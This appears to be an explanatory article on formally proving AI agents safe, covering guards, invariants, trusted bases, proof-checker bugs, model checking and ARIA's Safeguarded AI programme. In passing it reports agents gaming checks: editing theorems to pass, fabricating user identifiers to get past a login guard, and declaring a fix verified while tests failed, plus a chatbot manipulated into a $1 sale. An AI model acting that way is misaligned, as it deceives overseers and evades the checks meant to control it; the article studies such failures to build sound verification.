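# Proving AI agents safe, and justifying the axioms the proofs need

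## What does a proof that an AI agent is safe consist of?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a written requirement. Engineers use it for systems such as processor designs, operating-system kernels and railway signalling, where a rare fault is expensive or deadly and testing can cover only a small fraction of the situations the system will face. In recent years, some researchers have argued for formally verifying AI agents too. An *agent* here is a program that chooses actions and carries them out, such as sending an email, moving money or opening a valve, usually without a person approving each one. In many current agents, a large language model chooses the actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys the attempts to verify such agents. It treats an agent's output as a plan, meaning a finite sequence of actions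 drawn from the tools the agent can call, and treats verification as checking whether the plan satisfies a formal property.

A proof that an AI agent is safe covers every case, which no amount of testing does, but it starts from assumptions that nobody has proved. Some of these are claims about machinery, which people can check with instruments. Others are axioms of mathematics, including a few that could matter here but that few people find obvious and no experiment can test. Philosophers of mathematics have long asked whether there could be good reason to adopt such an axiom. This section breaks a safety proof into its parts to show why that question arises for AI agents.

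### The parts

A proof that an agent is safe starts with the requirement to be proved. A *safety property* is a statement that a system never enters any of a defined set of unacceptable states (Owicki and Lamport, 1982). The idea comes from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Earlier proof methods dealt with programs that run once and stop, but as Lamport later recalled, few programs made of several simultaneous processes were supposed to stop. So he split correctness into safety, which is about what a program is allowed to do, and liveness, which is about what it must eventually do.

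*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives an exact definition of a safety property. If an infinite run of a system violates the property, some finite opening stretch of that run already makes a violation unavoidable, however the run continues. A violation therefore happens at an identifiable moment, and a guard may be able to intervene just before it. The definition covers rules about history as well as rules about single states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Adding a timer to the description of the state turns this into a rule about single states.

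This sense of "safety" is narrower than the one common in discussions of AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the best-known argument for proofs about AI systems, uses the word for the most important requirements on a system's behaviour, whatever their logical form. The three components it proposes still apply directly here. The *specification* is a formal text that sets out which behaviour is allowed. The *world model* is a formal description of the environment, including how the agent's actions change it. The third component, the *verifier*, takes a little logic to explain.

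A *theory* is a set of axioms with rules of inference. A formal *proof* in a theory is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a small program, called a *proof checker*, can do it. A *verifier* is a program or agent that accepts an action, a program or another agent only when it comes with a proof that passes the verifier's proof checker.

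Three theories will come up repeatedly:

- Peano arithmetic (PA) is about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a handful of axioms for counting, addition and multiplication, plus induction: if 0 has some property, and if n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA contains one induction axiom for each property that its language can express.
- Higher-order logic (HOL) also allows statements about sets of numbers, functions, functions of functions and so on upwards. Several proof assistants (programs that help people write formal proofs and then check them) are built on it.
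- Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) treats every mathematical object as a set. Nearly all published mathematics fits inside it.

In their usual forms, each of the three is stronger than the one before and can prove that the earlier one is free of contradiction.

The main attraction of this arrangement for AI is that whoever writes the proof does not have to be trusted, because the checker will reject a bad proof. George Necula proposed the arrangement for ordinary software in 1997 as proof-carrying code. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) summarises it as a scheme in which an untrusted producer of code supplies a proof that the code satisfies the consumer's safety policy.

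### One small proof, worked in full

Water tanks are a common example in this field. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), a controller tries to keep a 100-litre tank from becoming empty or full. The example here uses a smaller tank.

The tank holds at most 10 units and starts with 4. At each step the agent proposes a whole number d, positive to add water and negative to remove it. A guard between the agent and the tank reads the current level L and computes L + d. If the result is between 0 and 10 inclusive, the guard lets the action through and the new level is L + d. Otherwise it blocks the action and the level stays at L. For example, if the tank holds 8 units and the agent proposes +5, the guard computes 13 and blocks the action, so the tank stays at 8.

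*Claim.* Write L(n) for the level after n steps. For every n, and for every sequence of proposals, L(n) lies between 0 and 10.

*Start.* L(0) = 4, which lies in the range.

*Step.* Suppose that L(n) is in the range, and let d be the agent's next proposal, which can be any whole number. If L(n) + d is in the range, the guard allows the action, so L(n + 1) = L(n) + d, which the guard has just checked is in the range. If L(n) + d is not in the range, the guard refuses the action, so L(n + 1) = L(n), which is in the range by assumption.

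By induction, L(n) lies in the range for every n. That completes the proof.

The agent appears in the proof only as the source of d, and d could be anything, so the proof applies equally to a stupid agent and a brilliant, hostile one. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this on a larger scale for the software layer through which a language-model agent acts. It models the AI as a procedure with an empty body that may return any action of the permitted type, and proves that the layer enforces its policy for every such action.

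Proofs of this shape depend on an *inductive invariant*, which *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) defines as a condition on states that holds in every initial state and that every transition preserves. If the invariant also rules out the bad states, the system is safe. In the tank example, the invariant is the same as the safety property, but this isn't always so. Suppose the inlet valve is slow, so that one extra unit always arrives in the step after the agent adds water. An addition that brings the level to exactly 10 is then within the limit, but the level reaches 11 a step later. The guard has to keep the level *plus the unit still in the pipe* at or below 10, and the proof has to use that stronger condition. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge.

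The theorem also doesn't show that the guard is useful. A guard that refused everything would satisfy it, and the tank would stay at 4 units forever. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, therefore also asks that a guard be transparent, meaning that it never blocks or alters an action of an agent that is following the rules. The tank guard is transparent, since it refuses only proposals that would take the tank's level out of range.

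### What the proof used

Here is everything that has to be right before somebody standing next to a real tank can rely on the theorem.

1. The level at the start lies between 0 and 10.
2. An action that the guard lets through changes the level by exactly d, and a refused action changes nothing.
3. Nothing else changes the level: no leak, no rain, no second pump.
4. Every action that the agent can take on the tank goes through the guard.
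5. The guard reads the true level, and the level does not change between the reading and the action.
6. The range is the right one. The tank really does hold 10 units, and overflowing and running dry are what its owner wants to prevent.
7. The guard that runs on the controller behaves like the guard in the proof, which depends on the compiler, the supporting software and the chip.
8. Whoever or whatever checked the proof made no mistake, and checked this claim rather than one that resembles it.
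9. The rules of logic, some elementary arithmetic, and induction are correct.

Items 1 to 6 are claims about the world, including what people want from it. Items 7 and 8 are assumptions that the tools can be trusted, and item 9 is the logical axioms. Together they form the *trusted base* of the proof, which is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it appears to mean.

The same three kinds turn up in proofs about serious systems. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and it has one of the most thorough correctness proofs of any software in use. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as specified, and that no device bypasses the processor to write to memory. It then adds two assumptions "of a different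 kind", that the axioms of higher-order logic are consistent and that the prover checked the proof correctly. Later work can shrink a trusted base. Klein (2009), an early account of the proof, also listed the compiler, but a later proof about the compiled code has removed that assumption on some processors. Some claims about the physical world will always remain in the trusted base.

The list for AI agents is similar, but some entries are less certain. Moon and Varshney remove the model, its training and its prompts from the trusted base. The base still includes the policy itself, the tools, and the assumption that every external effect of the agent passes through the layer they verified, which is item 4 again. Item 5 can be a much bigger problem than it is for a tank. Ray's example is an assistant that must never email personal data to an unapproved recipient. No gauge measures whether a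 message contains personal data, so a fallible classifier has to judge it, and the theorem's guarantee holds only if those judgements are correct.

### How much trust do the tools deserve?

seL4's advice on the tools is to worry about the physical assumptions first, since they are much more likely to cause trouble than the prover is. This still seems right for proofs that honest people write. But an AI agent that submits proofs to a verifier may not be honest, and a dishonest agent could exploit bugs in the proof checker. Lean is a widely used proof assistant, whose proof checker is called the kernel. On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug that would have let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of False, and therefore of any theorem. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel,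 and Lean's recommended procedure for checking dishonest proofs was immune. Six days later Lean fixed another bug, which did affect the recommended procedure.

The usual defence against a bug in a proof checker is a second checker written by someone else. Lean has one, nanoda, which did not share the kernel's bug. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the file that exposed the problem still got past a week-old version of nanoda, through an unrelated bug. The postmortem attributes the kernel bug to a missing check in the program, not a flaw in the underlying theory. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught it, so an accident was unlikely. But unlikely inputs matter most when a verifier faces a capable adversary. A checker is a small program, and people can repair it, compare it with others and attack it on purpose. Lean runs a public arena for this, with test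 files that a correct checker must reject.

Compilers and runtimes are larger, and their record is mixed. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using an AI agent to attack a file-compression library that other AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one bug in an unverified archive reader and another in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on.

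The second half of item 8 is that the checker checked the right claim. An agent that may edit the file containing the theorem can make its job easier by changing the theorem. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system in which language models write proofs about the timing of real-time software, therefore compares the file before and after the agent's edits and rejects any change outside the proof, apart from imports of trusted libraries. The comparison script then becomes part of the trusted base. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a reason for such suspicion. AI agents wrote over 44,000 lines of formal proof development for that project, and in each faulty case it describes, the agents' own checks had passed. Independent review and testing caught the faults. In one case, a verified checker could still print the wrong verdict because the fault was in the output step.

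### Consistent and sound

The axioms of a theory can be right in two senses. A theory is *consistent* if its axioms imply no contradiction. Anyone relying on proofs needs at least this, because in ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, including every false claim of safety. A theory is *sound* if all its theorems are true, which is a stronger requirement.

A theory can be consistent but unsound. Let Con(PA) be the arithmetical sentence that expresses the consistency of PA, and assume, as nearly all mathematicians do, that PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that PA then cannot prove Con(PA). Now add the negation of Con(PA) to PA as a new axiom. If a contradiction followed, PA would prove Con(PA). It cannot, so the enlarged theory is consistent. But the enlarged theory is unsound, because its new axiom amounts to the false claim that PA proves a contradiction.

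Because of this error, a verifier using the enlarged theory's axioms would certify that some tasks will finish when they never will. An example is a program that goes through all possible proofs in PA, one after another, and stops if it reaches a contradiction. The enlarged theory proves that this program stops, but the program actually runs for ever.

Safety properties of a fully described program, such as never entering a bad state, require less of the theory used to prove them. The theory only needs to be consistent and include basic arithmetic. If the program could enter a bad state, some finite run would lead there, and the theory could prove this by retracing the run step by step. A proof that the program never enters a bad state would then make the theory inconsistent. Consistency does not make the world model true, however, because the assumption that a tank does not leak can be consistent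 even if the tank leaks.

None of this is a worry for the tank itself, because its proof needs only a small part of PA, and induction on whole numbers is about as obvious as axioms get. The difficulty starts when the guard has to approve another verifier, which will act on its own proofs. The natural argument for approving it includes the step "whatever it proves is true", and if the two share their axioms, Gödel's theorem is an obstacle to proving that step. Logicians know axioms that would help, including reflection principles, which state that whatever a given theory proves is true, and large cardinal axioms, which state that certain enormous kinds of infinite sets exist. We can't settle whether such sets exist by observation or by running more tests. Because a proof moves trust from the agent to the assumptions, we need some other reason to accept assumptions that are neither obvious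 nor testable.

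## How are safety properties of AI agents proved today?

Today's methods differ mainly in what they assume about the language model that chooses an agent's actions. A proof about a guard, such as the one for the tank, assumes nothing about the model. Some methods check a plan the model has already written, and others assume the model will do each small step correctly. Still others analyse the arithmetic inside a neural network, but so far this has worked only for networks much smaller than a language model.

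Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026. The most common formal basis was temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, which 13 of the studies used. Four used theorem proving, and another four used methods based on graphs or automata. Nine had no single formal basis, and most of these relied on training or on one language model judging another's plan. These counts are only a rough guide to how common each method is. When three of the survey's authors repeated the search in September 2026, they found only 13 of the 38 studies. They also found ten older studies that the survey had missed and that all three thought belonged in it.

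### Guards around an unknown model

The guards described so far judge one action at a time. In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) proposes that an agent instead write its whole plan as a short program, which runs only after a separate checker has shown it to be safe.

One of Meijer's examples is a real incident in which somebody talked a car dealer's chatbot into selling a car for $1. In his scheme, the agent's answer is a program that amounts to a table of deals, with a customer, a car model and a price in each row. The dealer's business rules amount to a second table, which contains every permitted deal. The program is safe if every row of its table is also in the dealer's table.

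Such tables can be too long to compare row by row, so Meijer uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The solver looks for a deal that the plan allows and the rules forbid. Suppose the lowest permitted price is $30,000. If the plan is to sell the car for $1, the solver finds the price p = 1 and the guard rejects the plan. If the plan is to sell only at $30,000 or more, the solver has to find a price that is both at least $30,000 and below $30,000. It establishes that no such price exists, which proves that the plan satisfies the rule. After a rejection, the agent can write another plan with little effort.

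Meijer calls this arrangement watertight because a misleading plan fails the check regardless of why the model produced it. That seems right about the check itself, but the dealer still has to express its rules in logic, and Meijer's design uses software to translate the user's request into the formal specification. If somebody forgets to enter the minimum price for one type of car, the solver will approve selling it for $1.

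Dantas and colleagues describe the main research systems that work along similar lines. VeriGuard generates a policy, proves that it meets its specification before the agent starts, and then uses the policy to monitor the agent. AgentSpec checks each action against rules written in its own small language, and each rule takes milliseconds to evaluate. Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the language model is still writing a tool call, and uses an SMT solver to steer the model towards a call that obeys the rules. In tests on retail and airline tasks, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its score for completing tasks from 66.1% to 70.6%.

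Another study in the survey got much worse results when it tested a guard on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with two fairly small open-weight models. The guard stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. A blocked agent often made up a user identifier to get past the login check, and when the guard blocked that too, the agent made up another. The survey calls this loss of useful work the "verifier tax".

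Agent-C may have avoided the tax because it leads the model to a permitted action instead of only refusing the forbidden one. This is uncertain because the two studies used different models and nobody has replicated either result.

### Checking plans in temporal logic

Many rules for agents concern order, such as requiring a login before any access to customer data. Temporal logic can express these rules exactly. Consider an agent with a three-step plan:

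1. log in,
2. read a customer's record,
3. email the customer.

An "always" formula, written with G, requires something to hold at every step. The rule that the agent never emails an outsider is G ¬outsider, where ¬ means "not". To check it, one confirms that no step in the plan emails an outsider. The plan passes if the customer does not count as an outsider.

The rule that the agent never reads a record before logging in is a "never before" formula, written (¬read) W login, where W stands for "weak until". The formula φ W ψ is true of a plan if φ holds at every step, or if ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. Here the agent logs in at step 1, so no earlier step could break the rule, and the formula is true. If the first two steps were swapped, the agent would read the record before logging in, and the formula would be false. Nothing the agent did later could repair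 this, which makes the rule a safety property in the sense of Alpern and Schneider.

Checking one finished plan like this is easy, even if the plan is long. *Model checking* covers every path that a system could take. Suppose the agent's workflow has a branch that skips the login when a saved session exists. A model checker builds a graph of all the states the workflow can reach and searches it for a path that breaks the formula. It would find the path that uses the saved session and then reads the record, and report it as a counterexample. A person then has to decide whether the workflow is unsafe or whether the formula was too strict because a saved session should count as a login.

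AgentVerify, another system in the survey, represents the language model in the graph as a point where any of the available branches might be taken. The result then holds for every choice the model could make within the graph, but it does not cover actions that the graph leaves out.

Model checking works well when the workflow is fixed in advance. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentProof, which uses a related method, can check workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 workflows its developers tested, 55% failed a policy about human approval.

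However, the method is hard to apply to the many agents that plan as they go. The systems in the survey handled plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic software-engineering task may take hundreds. The difficulty is the number of possible states, which can double with each additional yes-or-no fact about the world, so 30 such facts allow more than a billion states. A monitor that checks each action as it comes up avoids this problem, but it can't rule out that the agent will reach a state where every way of finishing the task is forbidden.

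### Lean4Agent and the assumption that each step works

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models agent workflows in the proof assistant Lean. Each step has an instruction in English, a list of variables it reads and a list of variables it writes. Arrows show which steps can follow which. Lean first checks the workflow's structure and catches mistakes such as a step that reads a variable no earlier step has written.

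Another check concerns what the steps mean. Each step has a *precondition*, which must be true before it starts, and a *postcondition*, which should be true once it finishes. For example, a step that tests a bug fix might have the precondition that a description of the fix is available to it. Lean checks whether the postconditions of earlier steps guarantee each step's precondition.

The proof relies on an assumption about the language model that Wang and colleagues call *LLMExec*. Under this assumption, whenever the information Π available at the start of a step satisfies the step's precondition, running the model can produce new information Π′ that satisfies the postcondition. The theorem therefore guarantees that no step will begin without what it needs, provided the model succeeds at each step.

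A proof about a guard needs no such assumption. *LLMExec* requires only that a good result be possible, so the model might still produce a bad one in any particular run. Lean4Agent therefore also checks the record of a run afterwards. Lean evaluates the conditions that have a precise definition, Python programs test others, and a language model judges those that are stated only in English. A pass can depend on another model's opinion, so it isn't always a proof.

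In one run, an agent was trying to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The workflow had passed Lean's checks, but the agent declared its fix verified while tests were still failing, so the step did not achieve its postcondition. Later checks located the failure, and a language model rewrote the instruction to require tracing the whole chain of errors and running the relevant tests. The agent's next attempt succeeded.

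To test whether passing the meaning check predicts better performance, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write a collection of workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they randomly chose three workflows that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five language models. On 50 hard problems from SWE-Bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, the passing workflows solved 58.3% on average and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the passing workflows averaged 36.6% and the failing ones 27.5%.

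The gaps are substantial, but they come from only six workflows per benchmark. The passing workflows also had better-designed retry loops and clearer descriptions of their variables, and it's hard to tell how much these differences contributed to the gaps. The experiment suggests that the check is good at spotting badly designed workflows. It didn't measure safety, because the benchmarks scored only whether the agents got the right answer.

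A language model also writes the preconditions and postconditions, so they can contain errors too. The team checked all 1,460 by hand and found 36 mistakes, or about 2.5%. Correcting them did not change whether any workflow passed, but most of the mistakes made a condition too permissive, which could let an unsafe workflow pass.

### Bounding what a neural network can output

Another approach is to analyze the model's internals, which the methods so far don't do. A trained neural network is a long formula, so one can try to prove that a property holds for every output it could give over a range of inputs.

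Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. For example, a tiny network reads a sensor value x, always between −1 and 2, and sets the flow of water y into a tank. It has two neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and its output is y = a + 2b. To meet the safety requirement, y must never exceed 3.

The simplest method follows the range of possible values through the network:

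- x lies between −1 and 2, so a lies between 0 and 2.
- −x lies between −2 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1.
- y = a + 2b therefore lies between 0 and 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.

This doesn't prove the requirement, because 4 is more than 3. But the network can never output 4, because that would require both a = 2, which happens only when x = 2, and b = 1, which happens only when x = −1. The method doesn't account for the fact that both neurons have the same input x.

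Splitting the range at 0 fixes this. If x is between −1 and 0, then a = 0 and b is at most 1, so y is at most 2. If x is between 0 and 2, then b = 0 and a is at most 2, so y is again at most 2, and the requirement holds over the whole range.

There is also a way to do it without splitting. Between −1 and 2, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line joining its two endpoints, so a ≤ 2(x + 1)/3. In the same way, b ≤ (2 − x)/3. Putting these together gives

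y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 + 2(2 − x)/3 = 2.

The x cancels out, and a single calculation covers the whole range. In larger networks the straight-line bounds are usually looser than this, so some splitting is still necessary. Splitting on every neuron is infeasible because each one can double the number of cases, and a network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases. The strongest tools therefore tighten the straight-line bounds as much as they can and split only when the bounds are still too loose.

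*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest contest between such tools. α,β-CROWN, which works as described above, came first. Researchers, some from competing teams, proposed the test problems, and the table shows a selection of them.

| Problem | Size of network | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
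| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 45 networks with 300 neurons each | Ten properties of the turns that the networks advise |
| Control systems | About 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | A learned safety condition holds, and keeps holding, across a whole region of states |
| Sentence classification | About 4,000 parameters | Variants of a sentence stay in the right class |
| Image recognition with small transformers | Two or three layers | A tiny change to the pixels doesn't change the answer |
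| Image recognition with VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | Changing anything from one pixel to all 150,528 doesn't change the answer |

The control problems are the closest to the proofs described earlier, because the learned safety condition serves as an inductive invariant. Many of the other problems concern only small changes to particular examples. The sizes given are for problems the tools attempt, which they may not solve. The transformers share their basic design with language models but were cut down to make them easier to verify.

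The sentence problem shows why language is difficult for this approach. One of its networks is meant to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. The designers generated variants of each question, turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing all the variants. A tool then tries to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. If it succeeds, the proof covers infinitely many points, but a new way of asking the question could still fall outside the box.

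The tools also have to be trusted. When a tool finds a counterexample, the organisers can check it by running the network on it. They have no equally simple test for a claim that a property holds. A wrong answer therefore loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10, and some problems are included only to catch tools that wrongly report that a property holds. Even a correct calculation may not exactly match the real network, because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules on rounding this year. Under the old rules, two tools could give opposite answers to the same problem and both count as correct.

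### Turning a requirement into a formula

All of these methods need somebody to turn a requirement into a formula, and a small mistake in the formula can leave the real requirement unproved. Suppose a company wants its agent never to send a contract before a manager has approved it. The right formula is (¬send) W approve. A translator might instead write G(send → F approve), which means that whenever the agent sends a contract, an approval comes at that step or a later one. A plan to send the contract and get approval afterwards breaks the company's rule, but the checker would correctly report that the plan satisfies this second formula.

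Language models often make mistakes of this kind in the studies that Dantas and colleagues survey. On a benchmark called Planetarium, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. They found no study with a rate of mistakes in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks.

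The GPT-4o figures are old by the standards of the field, and newer models may well do better. The survey gives the figures a very low confidence rating because they come from a single benchmark. But the gap between grammar and meaning matters more than the exact numbers. Software can catch a badly formed formula immediately, but it can detect that a well-formed formula has the wrong meaning only if somebody already has a correct version to compare it with.

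Some systems reduce errors by asking the user questions or by breaking a long requirement into shorter pieces, but neither method guarantees that the final formula means what the user wanted.

### How well can language models write the proofs?

Writing proofs used to be the most laborious part of verifying software. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that verifying the seL4 microkernel took 22 person-years. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and ran to 100,000 lines, eight times the length of the compiler.

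Tu and colleagues built AutoRocq, an agent that writes proofs for the proof assistant Rocq. At each point, a language model decides whether to try a proof step or search for a useful fact that is already proved. If a step fails, Rocq returns an error, which the agent uses to choose what to do next. In one example, 48 of the agent's 59 attempted steps failed, but it still finished the proof in under three minutes. The failed steps did not affect the proof's validity, because Rocq checks the finished proof.

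AutoRocq proved 48.0% of a set of mathematical lemmas and 30.9% of a set of lemmas about programs. It did better than the five earlier systems in the comparison and also proved 12 lemmas about code from the Linux kernel.

Yao (2026), *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reports a much higher success rate on a different test, in which the model receives a specification in Lean and has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. A GPT-5.4 agent that could search Lean's mathematics library solved 95.0% of 423 such problems with up to 50 calls to the model.

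The two results aren't directly comparable, because AutoRocq has to work with existing programs, however awkward, while Yao's agent can choose a program that is easy to prove things about. The models also differ. But a score of 95% leaves the benchmark little room to measure further progress, and Yao calls for harder problems taken from modern code.

Yao also tested organising the search by having one agent direct several others that try different approaches. The best version solved more problems of medium difficulty and used less text, but a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest problems.

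In both studies, the model started from a statement that was already formal, so neither result shows that a model can work out what an agent should be forbidden to do. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is writing the specification and making sure it is right.

### Proofs and statistical guarantees

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long a language model will take to write a proof by trial and error. It divides the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding the invariants and satisfying an SMT solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the model tries that stage again.

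Let m be the average number of attempts that one stage takes. The model always makes at least one attempt. With probability 1 − δ the attempt fails, and the model is back where it started, with another m attempts to go on average. So

m = 1 + (1 − δ)m,

which gives m = 1/δ. Four stages take 4/δ attempts on average. If half of all attempts succeed, that comes to 8 attempts, and if one in ten succeeds, it comes to 40.

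The mathematics is sound but depends on strong assumptions. The chance of success has to be the same at every stage and on every attempt, and earlier failures can't affect it. But in practice, failures are often informative. If a model has failed to prove something 40 times, a likely explanation is that the program has a bug and no proof exists. In that case δ is 0 and the process never ends. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that δ is greater than 0, but a user can't know in advance whether that assumption holds.

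Dantas and colleagues tested the bound in more than 90,000 simulated runs. All of them finished, and the average time was close to the prediction. The simulation drew the number of attempts from the same probability formula that the theorem assumes, so the results confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about how real language models behave. Dantas and colleagues accept that δ may drift in practice, and recommend monitoring the success rate and resetting the model when it falls.

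Even where its assumptions hold, the bound applies to waiting time, not safety. Any assurance of safety comes from the proof that the checker finally accepts, and the number of attempts doesn't affect how good that proof is.

Other statistical guarantees are about safety itself. ProbGuard, one of the systems that Dantas and colleagues survey, records many runs of an agent, models how likely the agent is to move from one state to another, and uses the model to warn of violations before they happen. In driving simulations it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation without any false alarms, and in household tasks it cut unsafe behaviour by about 65%. It also has mathematical bounds on its errors, which get tighter as it records more runs.

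A monitor like this can be useful when nobody can write down exactly which actions are dangerous. But its error bounds apply only if future runs resemble the recorded ones, and an attacker can try to make them differ. The tank theorem doesn't require the agent's future behavior to resemble its past behavior.

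## How are a proof's assumptions about the world justified?

The proof about the water tank assumes that nothing changes the level except the actions the guard allows. This assumption works like an axiom, because the proof checker accepts it without argument and later steps can use it. Logic can't justify the assumption, because a tank that lets in rain is logically possible. Somebody has to inspect the tank to find out whether rain gets in.

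If rain does get in, the guard needs a new design as well as a new proof. Suppose up to one unit can fall in each step. The original guard can only block actions, which doesn't stop the rain. If the agent does nothing and one unit falls at every step, the tank goes from 4 units to 11 in seven steps. A safe guard needs its own drain. It lets an action through only if L + d is between 0 and 9. Otherwise it blocks the action, and if the tank is full it also drains one unit. The level is then always between 0 and 9 before the rain and between 0 and 10 after it.

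The new proof covers every pattern of rain within the limit, so it doesn't depend on a weather forecast. But it still assumes that the rain stays within the limit, and two units of rain in one step could make the tank overflow.

The specification is an assumption too, since no proof can show that 10 units is the limit the owner should care about.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues tried to work out how good these assumptions need to be. They argue that above some risk threshold, the developers of an AI system should have to show that it is safe, and that testing alone can't show this. They want a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. They grade the world model, the specification and the verifier into levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table lists some of these levels.

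| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | 3: handwritten formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
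| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They judge that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high level for the verifier can't make up for a low one for the world model, because even a flawless proof that an agent is safe in a simulator doesn't show that it is safe in the real world.

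At level 5 for the world model, a proof uses no world model, so it can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. It might show that an assistant never emails an address outside an approved list, but it can't show that the emails never harm anyone, since that depends on what people do after reading them.

People are hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling them much as the tank proof handles rain. The model includes a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the proof has to cover all of them. This avoids needing a theory of human psychology, but the larger the set, the fewer actions the agent can safely take.

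A world model can also come with an estimate of how often it is wrong. Suppose a proof shows that a system stays safe for n steps if the model is right, and the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε in each step. The system then stays safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ,

because the model has to be right n times in a row. If ε is one in a thousand and the system runs for a thousand steps, the guarantee is only about 37%. If ε is one in a million, it is 99.9%. Long runs therefore need extremely accurate models. The proof doesn't supply ε, which has to come from observation.

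Some people object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying AI systems are ones that could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be impossible in a world that nobody could model. They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

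Making the beliefs explicit is a good idea, but the argument from dangerous plans is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a proof of safety has to cover all of them.

### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has built a research programme on this idea, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme's budget was £59 million, according to *Safeguarded AI*, an ARIA web page from before the programme changed course. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

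The programme has since changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but cancelled the competition because general-purpose models seemed likely to acquire many of the same skills.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA has moved the £18 million meant for that work into tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann also thinks that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme will end in late 2027, and ARIA is accepting proposals for the current funding round until 31 October 2026.

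ARIA is starting with cybersecurity because it considers the need urgent and expects results quickly. Software is also easier to model than most of the world, which probably helps. One of Dalrymple's ideas was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A proof about a firewall needs a model of the program and of what an attacker can send it, but not of the physical water system.

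The new tools won't remove the need to justify assumptions. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants people to have much better ways to audit both.

### How much of the world can anyone model?

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, claimed that proofs could stop a terrorist at every stage of designing, making and releasing a virus. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that claims like this were far too ambitious for the near future, and Omohundro replied to him at length. Hatfield-Dodds liked formal verification but also thought that many papers claimed too much for it (*Formal Verification is Overrated*, 2024).

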